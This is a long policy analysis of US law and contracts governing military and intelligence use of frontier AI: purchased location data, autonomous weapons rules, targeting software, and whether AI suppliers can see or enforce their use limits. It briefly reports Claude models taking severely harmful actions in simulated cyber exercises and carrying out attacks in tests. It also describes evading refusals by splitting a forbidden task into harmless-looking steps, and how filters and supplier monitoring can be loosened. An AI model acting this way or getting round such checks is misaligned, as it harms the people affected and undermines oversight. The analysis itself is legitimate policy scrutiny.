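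Purchased location records usually carry an advertising ID, a code assigned to each phone, instead of the owner's name. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has argued that this removes any Fourth Amendment problem. The argument is weak, because a phone that spends every night at the same house is usually easy to match to someone who lives there. Advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence warned that agencies can often identify people by combining purchased datasets, and recommended that agencies consider how this affects what counts as information about US persons.

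When the model writes the profiles, it infers things that are not in the data. It might infer a person's religion from weekly visits to a mosque, an illness from trips to a clinic, or political views from attendance at a rally. None of the laws described above clearly forbids the agency from drawing these inferences from records it lawfully holds. The query rules do not apply, because the data did not come from Section 702. The 2024 framework might require extra care if it still applies. Trump's June memorandum adds no surveillance limit.

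Police who want to arrest someone or search a home based on a profile still need the usual legal grounds, and a defendant can challenge the evidence in court. The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish people for their politics. These protections help only people who find out what happened. If an agency uses a profile to put someone on a list for closer attention, that person may never learn that the profile exists.

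AI makes the most difference to the cost of writing the profiles. The figures here are round assumptions, not any supplier's actual prices. Suppose ordinary software first condenses each person's records to 20,000 tokens, the fragments of words by which AI companies charge, and the model then writes a 1,000-token profile. At $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, each profile costs 5 cents, and a million profiles cost $50,000.

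An analyst might take two hours to do the same work on one person's file. A million files would take two million hours, or about 1,000 analysts working for a year. At $100 an hour, including overheads, that is $200 million, or 4,000 times the cost of the model. Even if the records were ten times longer and the computing ten times more expensive, the model would cost about $4.1 million, roughly 2% of the cost of the analysts.

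Checking the results would cost more than producing them. If an analyst spent five minutes on each profile, the checks would take about 83,000 hours and add more than $8 million to the cost. An agency would be tempted to check only the people the model flagged as suspicious. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a hundred, that group would include about 10,000 innocent people.

Large surveillance programs also used to be more visible because human analysts were expensive. An agency that wanted 1,000 more analysts would have to ask Congress for the money and explain why it needed them, but it could probably find $50,000 for computing in its existing budget. Rostoum's essay for CEPA is too reassuring about the legal limits that remain. It describes Americans' incidentally collected messages as not analyzed, but the FBI's record of queries shows that agencies do search them.

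### The argument that existing rules are enough

Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, defended the FBI's purchases at the March hearing. He said that because anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should be able to buy it too if that helps catch a child abuser or a cartel leader. He compared the data to trash left on the curb, which the Supreme Court in 1988 allowed police to search without a warrant.

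Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, prefers the comparison to agents paying a landlord for the key to someone's apartment, which would not make their search lawful. *Chatrie* weakens the trash comparison, since Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy just by doing ordinary things on a phone. Private buyers do face few restrictions, as Cotton says, but they cannot arrest anyone. As Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said, a car rental company "can't send armed federal agents to bust down your door".

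A stronger defense is that other legal limits still bind agencies when one area of law has a gap. Agencies need a lawful mission, and the attorney general's procedures still apply to data they have bought. Courts have also adapted the Fourth Amendment before. The government argued in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* that a person whose phone shares data with a company loses the amendment's protection, and it lost both times. A lawyer who told an agency today that it could profile a million Americans would be taking a real legal risk, especially if the results led to prosecutions.

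Some automated analysis of open data is also plainly legitimate. ODNI credits commercial satellite images with helping the United States warn its allies that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Foreign governments can buy location data about Americans, and a U.S. agency may have to analyze that data to learn what it reveals about troops or intelligence officers. A law that banned models from processing any purchased data about Americans would prevent this defensive work.

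These replies show that purchased data can be useful and that the law sets some limits, but they do not establish Parnell's claim that mass surveillance is already illegal. The profiling in the example remains possible unless a court, an agency lawyer or Congress stops it. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security told Axios that it is "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control of its tools within the law, but that the lack of clear, current rules creates distrust between government and industry.

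A bipartisan group in Congress introduced a new version of the Government Surveillance Reform Act in March, which would require federal agencies to get a warrant before buying Americans' data. That would stop the purchase in the example, but it would not by itself control what models do with data that an agency already has.

### What counts as mass surveillance

The simplest definitions of mass surveillance are too narrow or too broad. A definition limited to intercepting private messages would leave out purchased data, while one covering any large database that includes people not suspected of wrongdoing would count tax records as mass surveillance.

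*Chatrie* shows how hard it is to count the people under surveillance. In the first stage, Google gave police anonymous data on 19 users. Chatrie's lawyers said Google had to search the records of all 500 million of the service's users to find them. They compared this to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one might contain stolen goods. The government could reply that it had looked at only 19 people and named three. The Supreme Court did not settle which description is better.

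AI makes this harder, because a model can process everyone's data and show a human only a few names. If surveillance begins when an official reads a file, the agency in the example could profile a million people and say it had surveilled only 50. But counting machine processing as surveillance would also cover a filter that deletes Americans' data to protect their privacy.

A definition based on what the system produces would avoid some of this. It could cover any system that draws conclusions about large numbers of identifiable people in the United States without grounds to suspect each of them. That would include the million profiles but exclude satellite images and a search for one named suspect. It would probably also include the routine screening of airline passengers, which few people want to ban, so the rule would need exceptions. It would also need a numerical threshold, since nobody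 has agreed whether "mass" starts at 1,000 people or at a million.

Officials do not always define the surveillance terms they use. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, once noted that a presidential directive on signals intelligence did not formally define the term. A contract with Anthropic or OpenAI that bans mass surveillance without defining it leaves the parties to argue over the definition after the system is in use.

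### People outside the United States

If the million people in the example were foreigners living in France, most of the American limits would not apply. The Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners abroad. Section 702 was written to let agencies collect their messages, and Executive Order 12333 allows agencies to intercept more. The special procedures for US persons would not cover them. Anthropic's exception would not have protected them either, because it covered only surveillance of Americans.

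In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, Irion (2026), a law professor in Amsterdam, argues that this makes the rest of the world a legitimate target of mass surveillance with AI. As an example of what is already possible, Irion cites reports that the Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud to store and analyze millions of Palestinians' phone calls. International agreements offer little help, because most have national security exceptions that each government largely interprets for itself.

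Irion goes slightly too far in writing that no national rules restrain the US military. President Biden's order on safeguards for signals intelligence was still in force in March, as Irion acknowledges, and it gives foreigners some protection. But it is doubtful how strictly the current administration applies it. The order also covers only signals intelligence, such as intercepted calls, and ODNI's advisers treated purchased data as a separate category, so an agency that bought the location records of a million French people would probably not have to follow it.

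Irion wants binding international rules and suggests that the European Union demand the same safeguards for its citizens' data as Americans get for theirs. Equal treatment would clearly improve protection for messages, since agencies may not target Americans under Section 702. It would do much less for purchased data, because Americans have no settled protection there.

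## Whether current weapons rules already draw the line

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) states that US policy does not require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who chooses each target before a weapon attacks it, although officials and world leaders often cite such a requirement. Many people, including some Pentagon officials, believe it exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) likewise explains that US policy does not prohibit the military from developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

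Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not require a human operator to be in the loop, though Pentagon officials describe the rules differently. One cited the directive for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This may accurately describe what the military does, since Just Security knows of no reports that the United States has deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons. But the military could change that practice without breaking a rule.

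### How the directive classifies weapons

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. The current public version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classifies weapons by what the operator does:

- **Autonomous:** once activated, the weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- **Operator-supervised autonomous:** the weapon can do the same, but an operator can step in and stop it. People often call this having a human "on the loop".
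- **Semi-autonomous:** the weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

A missile that steers itself toward a tank chosen by a soldier is semi-autonomous, however advanced its guidance. A drone sent to find and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of tank, unlike a particular formation of tanks, does not count as a specific target group.

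Just Security describes a case the definitions don't settle. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether an officer selected those targets or the drones did. The directive does not specify how tightly bounded a target group must be, or how long an officer's selection stays valid.

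### The standard of human judgment

The military must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. Nobody has to control the weapon at the moment it fires, because a commander can also exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use it.

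Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. The Pentagon has a reasonable answer to the first complaint, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile while planners may have days to prepare a strike on a bridge, and one fixed rule would not suit both.

But people can learn what a flexible standard means only by seeing how officials apply it. Lawyers know roughly what an "unreasonable" search is because courts publish their decisions. The Pentagon publishes nothing comparable about weapons, and a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular system.

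Some of the directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for more input. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to deactivate it. Engineers can test whether a weapon meets these requirements, which would rule out a drone that keeps looking for targets after its mission should have ended.

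### Two reviews by senior officials

Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking military officer, must approve both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research and engineering before development and from the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

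In the first review, the officials mostly examine designs and plans. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that there is a test plan and a preliminary legal review. In the second review, they examine results, including those from tests under realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. They also check that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves, that someone will monitor it in the field, and that operators understand its limits.

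An approved weapon has to be approved again if its algorithms change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Frontier models could trigger this often, because Hegseth wants the newest ones in use within 30 days of release. In Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity exercise, the share of runs with severely harmful actions differed widely between Claude models released in the same year. A cautious reviewer would therefore treat a new model as a substantial change, but an official under orders to move fast might treat it as an update that doesn't need new approval.

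The directive does not ban any class of weapon, as Horowitz, then the official responsible for it, said when the 2023 version came out, according to Breaking Defense (2023). A weapon that seeks out and attacks people without supervision would need both approvals, but three senior officials could lawfully give them if the legal review found no problem.

### Exemptions and waivers

All semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks and do not target people. Similar exemptions cover weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and those that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Exempt weapons must still be tested and allow for human judgment, and officials must document why a weapon qualifies.

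Michael's example of a drone swarm that approaches a base too fast for a person to react fits the exemption for defending bases. The Pentagon could already build an automated defense against it without asking the three senior officials, as long as an operator could shut it off. Anthropic's exception might still have kept Claude out of such a system, depending on whether a supervised weapon counts as "fully" autonomous.

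The directive does not apply to some technologies, including mines, unarmed platforms and autonomous tools for cyberspace. The cyberspace exclusion covers the kind of attack that Claude models carried out against real companies during tests.

The deputy defense secretary can waive both senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define that phrase or limit how long a waiver lasts.

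The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of issuing one of these waivers. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon must submit to Congress through 2029.

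These notices make it harder to skip the reviews quietly, but they can arrive a month after the waiver, when troops may already have used the weapon. The section neither lets the committees block a waiver nor requires anyone to publish the notice. If officials classify a weapon as semi-autonomous, they need no waiver, so Congress gets no notice.

Section 1061 also applies to any directive that replaces this one. But if a new directive dropped the senior reviews, the deputy secretary would have nothing to waive. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may create another gap, because it can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The reporting duty covers waivers "under" the directive, and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the board's waivers come from Hegseth's January memorandum instead. That reading would defeat the section's purpose, but nobody seems to have tested it.

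### The update due in September

The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. The fiscal 2024 NDAA requires the defense secretary to report and explain any change to the defense committees within 30 days. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that.

No new version of the directive appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether one exists or what it changes. The Pentagon could have revised the directive without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April, but in that case the defense committees should have received an explanation.

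Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth on June 12 that he was concerned a quick rewrite of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy might cut testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Besides civilian deaths, he worried that an ally might close its bases or airspace to American forces if a US weapon killed its troops or civilians, and that an enemy could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Gallego told NOTUS the following week that he had not received a reply.

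Horowitz is less worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. That is a good reason to expect the military to test for reliability, but a weaker reason to expect limits on weapons that reliably carry out orders a commander should not have given. Horowitz also told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions about force.

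The Pentagon may also set up its planned Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for Congress. According to a memo quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the required legislation.

### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict would still apply if the Pentagon withdrew the directive. Three of its rules matter most for choosing targets. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a smaller bomb or calling off an attack that turns out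 to be a mistake.

These rules limit what a military may attack and how carefully it must decide, but they do not specify how much of this a machine may do. The US government has argued that automated targeting could help soldiers comply because it can hit military objects more accurately and with less risk to civilians. This is plausible for a weapon that recognizes its target well. Proportionality is harder to automate because it requires someone to weigh civilian lives against a military gain, and no sensor can measure when the harm becomes excessive.

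Lawyers also review new weapons before the military buys or modifies them. The United States never ratified the 1977 treaty that requires these reviews, but the Pentagon's policies require them. The directive applies them to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The lawyers check whether the weapon, used as intended, would comply with domestic and international law. Commanders and their legal advisers, not the reviewers, are responsible for approving each later attack.

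This process suits a missile, which has a narrow purpose and changes little after delivery. It is harder to know what a lawyer should review when the product is a general-purpose model that can both summarize reports and rank targets. The reviews are also getting faster. In September, Hegseth signed a memo under which lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Non-weapon systems, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. Ten days may be enough to review a simple jammer, but would be very short for a weapon whose behavior depends on a new AI model.

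### Software that proposes targets

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems" and leaves the definition of a weapon system to the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms. A frontier model that drafts a target list does not fire weapons itself, and if officials consider it a planning tool, the directive does not apply to it.

They could instead consider it part of a weapon system. But the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify possible targets, suggest them to an operator and rank the ones the operator has selected, as long as the operator chooses the targets. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, so the three officials would not have to approve the model under either interpretation.

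The remaining rules for such software are weaker. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for "responsible AI", including real-time monitoring. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials in charge of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four of the 10 said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most teams had taken at least initial steps and some projects were at an early stage, so the survey does not show that the Pentagon ignores the tenets. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said a memo is less binding than a department instruction.

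The April targeting doctrine also covers this kind of software. According to the Bloomberg report on NDTV, it warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them. The doctrine also suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

AI agents are even harder to classify. In June the Pentagon announced a network of agents for battle management and targeting, and its chief AI officer promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". Just Security points out that it is unclear where agents that plan and carry out several steps would fall in the directive's categories. One agent might task a drone to photograph a site, a second might match the picture to a list of military buildings, and a third might recommend a bomb. None of these agents is a weapon,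 but they would have made most of the choices behind the recommendation before a person saw it.

### A thousand targets in one day

If software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours and one officer approves or rejects each of them without taking a break, the officer has about 86 seconds per target. A rate of 1,000 targets a day matches the reported pace of the first day of the Iran campaign, when Claude helped orchestrate the attacks, according to NOTUS. The public does not know how many people reviewed those targets or how long they took, so the example of a single officer is hypothetical.

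Under the directive's definitions, the officer makes the decision. A person selected every target, so even if the software were part of a weapon system, that system would be semi-autonomous. The definition doesn't require a minimum time for each target. The system would still be semi-autonomous if the officer had eight seconds per target, or if the officer approved targets in a batch after glancing at a map, provided that approving the batch counted as selecting individual targets.

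The standard of appropriate human judgment is less clear. The directive requires weapon controls that let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets. In 86 seconds, an officer could read a short summary and look at a photograph, but probably couldn't find out where the information came from or ask for a newer photograph. A strict reviewer might conclude that the officer's decision is not informed. But this requirement applies only to weapon systems, so it would not cover the software if the Pentagon considers it a planning tool.

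The law of armed conflict applies however the Pentagon classifies the software. Whether 86 seconds is enough to review a target under that law depends on what happened before the target reached the officer. If analysts had spent months studying 1,000 fixed military sites, 86 seconds might be enough to confirm that nothing important had changed. But if the model had assembled the list overnight from intercepted messages and satellite images, the officer would be the first person to check it, and 86 seconds would rarely be enough to verify a target or weigh the danger to civilians.

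The law requires only feasible precautions, so a military could argue that it had no time to do more. This argument is strong when troops are under fire but much weaker for a planned campaign, because the military could assign more people. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 officers working one eight-hour shift each. A large military can assign that many officers for the opening day of a war.

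If 2% of 1,000 proposed targets were wrong, the list would contain 20 mistakes. An officer who caught half of them would still approve 10 attacks on the wrong place. The officer would probably become less attentive, since someone who has just approved 300 sound proposals has little reason to suspect the next one. A commander could measure this by secretly adding known mistakes to the list in an exercise and counting how many the officer catches.

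More time helps only if the officer uses it to check a separate source. Early in the Iran war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school next to a naval base in Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. NOTUS reports that outdated data had apparently labeled the school a military facility. Whether AI software proposed the target is not publicly known. An officer who saw only the old label might have approved the strike after 10 minutes as easily as after 86 seconds. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could catch such errors, for example by comparing each target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review.

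### Whether "fully autonomous" is a usable line

Critics of limits like Anthropic's, which cover only fully autonomous weapons, argue that a military can comply by having one person press a button while machines do everything else. The officer with 86 seconds per target shows that this objection is serious. An almost entirely autonomous system can have the same effects as a fully autonomous one without breaking the rule.

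Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how the military uses it. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defense company, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A change in settings or orders could make the same drone an autonomous weapon. A supplier of the drone's software would need to know how troops were operating it.

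Experts also disagree about whether particular weapons are fully autonomous. Just Security describes Russia's V2U drone as reportedly able to choose and attack targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the V2U fully autonomous but also states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". A contract that uses "fully autonomous" without defining it will not settle many disputes if specialists cannot apply the term consistently to one drone.

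Bondar and Mande want to extend the Pentagon's definition to software. Under their definition, an autonomous weapon system would be any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or runs as the program that commands many munitions. They argue that the program makes the decision to strike, so rules that cover only the drone miss the most important part. They also want the military to start experimenting with autonomy immediately. Their definition would cover a network of agents that ordered strikes by itself, but not the software in the example above, because a human intervenes every 86 seconds.

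Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues make a broader proposal in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). They argue that thresholds such as "full autonomy" exclude most systems already in use, while the usual US definition includes old technology such as naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. They would require extra oversight for any system that meets two conditions. The system must depend on modern AI to function and carry the risks typical of AI, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings. The AI must also have some degree of autonomy in contributing to decisions or advice on lethal force, "with or without human oversight".

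This definition clearly covers software that proposes targets, however long the officer takes, but it may cover too much. A model that translates an intercepted message could contribute to a decision on lethal force if the message reveals where a commander is hiding. Three senior officials could not personally review every such model and all its updates. The Pentagon would need lighter checks for translation and stricter ones for target lists, similar to the risk tiers in the Senate's pending defense bill.

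Just Security favors clearer definitions over an overhaul. Clarifying when a group of targets is specific enough would help an officer whose drones arrive after the tanks have scattered. But this change would not bring planning software under the directive unless the Pentagon also adopted Just Security's suggestion to place AI agents in its categories.

The narrow line still has some value. A ban on weapons that choose their own victims would prevent the most direct form of what Amodei fears, a drone army that needs only a few operators. It is also easier to explain to a soldier than a rule about contributing to decisions. But it would not cover the military's reported use of Claude in Iran to help people find and rank targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' definition would cover that use, but would lead to more oversight rather than a ban. Anthropic has not asked for a ban on that use either.

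## Whether AI companies can see and enforce limits on government use

The law can allow an agency to profile Americans with data it has bought, and can allow software to draw up target lists that an officer barely has time to check. A supplier's use restrictions may be the only rules against some of these uses. To enforce them, the supplier must be able to detect violations and respond to them. On a classified network, its ability to do either depends largely on who runs the computers.

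### What a supplier can see

Anthropic's executives responded under oath to the Pentagon's accusation that the company could sabotage Claude in wartime. Ramasamy, who set up the team that puts Claude into national security systems, declared in March that Anthropic has no back door or remote "kill switch", according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). AIChief reported that a contractor manages the system on which Claude runs, which is "air-gapped", or disconnected from outside networks.

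This testimony helped Anthropic in the California court, where the government backed away from its claim that the company had secret access. But a company that cannot interfere with lawful operations also cannot stop forbidden ones. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the girls' school in Iran, he said he did not know.

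OpenAI chose a different arrangement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud and runs its own safety software alongside them, which lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If this works as described, OpenAI can see much more of how the government uses its models than Anthropic could.

Outsiders cannot check how much OpenAI sees of the government's use of its models. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of Pentagon AI contracts through a lawsuit, but the government had blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may include one.

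### Refusals trained into the model

Training a model to refuse certain requests is the supplier's only tool that works without any connection to the supplier, so it still works on an air-gapped network. But the model has little information beyond what the user and the surrounding software provide. From a table of phone locations, it cannot determine whether a judge issued a warrant, and often cannot determine whether the phones belong to Americans. If it refuses whenever it is uncertain, it will block legitimate work, but if it always complies in those cases, it will help with some forbidden work.

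Users can also split a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless. With open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, the customer can modify the model itself. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* describes this as useful for defense work.

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to a contract document released to The Intercept (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says that the document was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI's account is plausible, since buyers often ask for more than they get, but none of the released papers was marked as a draft.

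Refusals also carry a legal risk for the supplier, because the federal appeals court in Washington treated Anthropic's training of Claude as a way of influencing the model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### Filters

A filter is a separate program that checks prompts or answers and can flag or block them. The supplier can update it without training a new model. The filter in Claude Gov only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't read. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, while Google agreed to adjust its filter settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google's filters may still prevent accidents, but they cannot enforce a limit on a customer who can have them loosened.

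A filter also needs people to check its alerts. Users of the unclassified GenAI.mil platform wrote tens of millions of prompts in five months, according to a Pentagon figure that Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, quoted in a letter to Hegseth. If that means 30 million, the average was about 200,000 a day. Suppose a classified network carried the same traffic and the filter wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand. The filter would raise 200 false alarms a day, which seven reviewers with security clearances could handle at 15 minutes each. If AI agents increased the traffic a hundredfold, the supplier would need more than 600 reviewers.

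A company the size of OpenAI could probably afford the smaller team. The harder problem is finding out why an analyst wrote a suspicious prompt, since only the customer can explain that.

### Engineers with security clearances

OpenAI's approach is to place its own staff where the military uses its models. Biddle found that the February 27 amendment to OpenAI's contract allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations. OpenAI says safety researchers with security clearances will also be "in the loop".

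Engineers on site could notice things that no filter would, such as an odd series of requests from one office. But their clearances bar them from describing a classified use to the public, or to colleagues who lack the clearance or the need to know. They are also there to help government staff use the system, which leaves them badly placed to police those staff. The clauses OpenAI has published do not give its staff a right to inspect records or stop a query.

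### Ending the contract

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would first have to know about the breach.

What a supplier can do when it ends a contract also depends on where the model runs. A copy installed on the customer's computers keeps running after the contract ends, so the supplier would have to ask a court to stop its use. A cloud supplier can cut off the service itself. The ability to do so is probably the strongest tool any AI company has, and Trump told agencies to guard against it in NSPM-11. If the Pentagon applied that memorandum strictly to OpenAI, the company could lose this ability and perhaps its freedom to update its filters. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has asked OpenAI to give up either.

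Anthropic never tried to cut off the military, and it offered to help with the transition, including through continued support from its engineers. Doing otherwise would have been risky, because Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful during the phase-out.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. Now that the network has several suppliers, a company's threat to leave gives it much less leverage.

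### Usage policies and contract terms

A government contract can override an AI company's published usage policy, which applies to customers in general. Freedom Bunker reported that in November Michael was still citing Anthropic's general ban on "battlefield management applications" against the company, long after it had offered the Pentagon terms with only two exceptions.

In a statement published by Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) lists mass domestic surveillance, war crimes and torture among the illegal activities that its general policy prohibits. A customer could argue that the ban doesn't cover profiling people with purchased data, because that is legal.

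The Pentagon contracts matter more, but the public has seen only parts of them. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* points out that Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses whether or not they were legal, while OpenAI started from "all lawful purposes" and added conditions. The table compares the published or reported terms.

| | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
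| General permission | Any use except two | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" | System "should not" do domestic mass surveillance |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Not without appropriate human oversight and control |
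| Control of filters | Company cannot see the risk scores | Company keeps full discretion | Company adjusts them on request |
| Who judges a breach | Company wanted to judge unlisted cases, according to Michael | No judge named in the published clauses; company may terminate | Company has no right to veto lawful decisions |

### OpenAI's surveillance terms

OpenAI's first version, signed on February 27, barred "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information and required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other existing rules. These terms added very little to existing law. An agency could argue that monitoring was not "unconstrained" if any internal rule applied to it, or that records anyone could buy were not "private".

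After widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two clauses on March 2. One says the system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the other, the Pentagon accepts that this prohibits deliberately tracking them with purchased personal data.

The amendment is an improvement because it covers the practice that worries Amodei most and that no court has ruled out. It also leaves out the word "mass", so nobody has to decide how many people must be under surveillance before the ban applies.

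The ban still has two weak points. The word "intentionally" leaves out Americans whose data an agency picks up while looking at someone else, and Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts allow such incidental surveillance. The opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", could mean that the Pentagon must follow the ban as well as the law, or that the ban prohibits only what the law already prohibits. Government lawyers would have reason to prefer the second reading, because a literal ban on tracking any American would also stop the military from tracking a suspected spy in its own ranks.

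OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services. The two clauses OpenAI published do not include this promise. Serving those agencies would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI and the Pentagon could sign one without telling the public.

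It is also hard to tell which work a contract covers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), OpenAI's head of national security partnerships told a colleague that the company's Pentagon contract does not cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs most intelligence activity. But only some of the Defense Intelligence Agency's work falls under Title 50, so an analyst there could presumably do Title 50 work and other work on the same day.

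### Google and the other suppliers

Google's reported terms are weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that the April contract contains language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

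*Google's Gemini AI cleared for classified Pentagon operations* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that AI should not be used for "surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". It is unclear whether the oversight condition applies only to weaponry or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, mass surveillance would be acceptable as long as a person supervised it.

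Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have accepted similar "any lawful purpose" language, according to Fortune (2026), but the details are not public. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. Google's contract suggests that either the Pentagon did not offer them to Google or Google accepted weaker terms. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements announced in May. She also asked whether they were identical and whether any supplier got terms that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic. No answer appears to have become public by early December.

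### Clauses that depend on current policy

OpenAI's weapons clause applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the clause does not apply to a weapon that has passed the senior reviews, and that a model could therefore direct it.

The Pentagon could make the clause even weaker without amending the contract, because it writes the policy that determines when the clause restrains it. If it rewrote Directive 3000.09 to require less human involvement, there would be fewer cases in which "Department policy requires human control", so the ban would apply less often.

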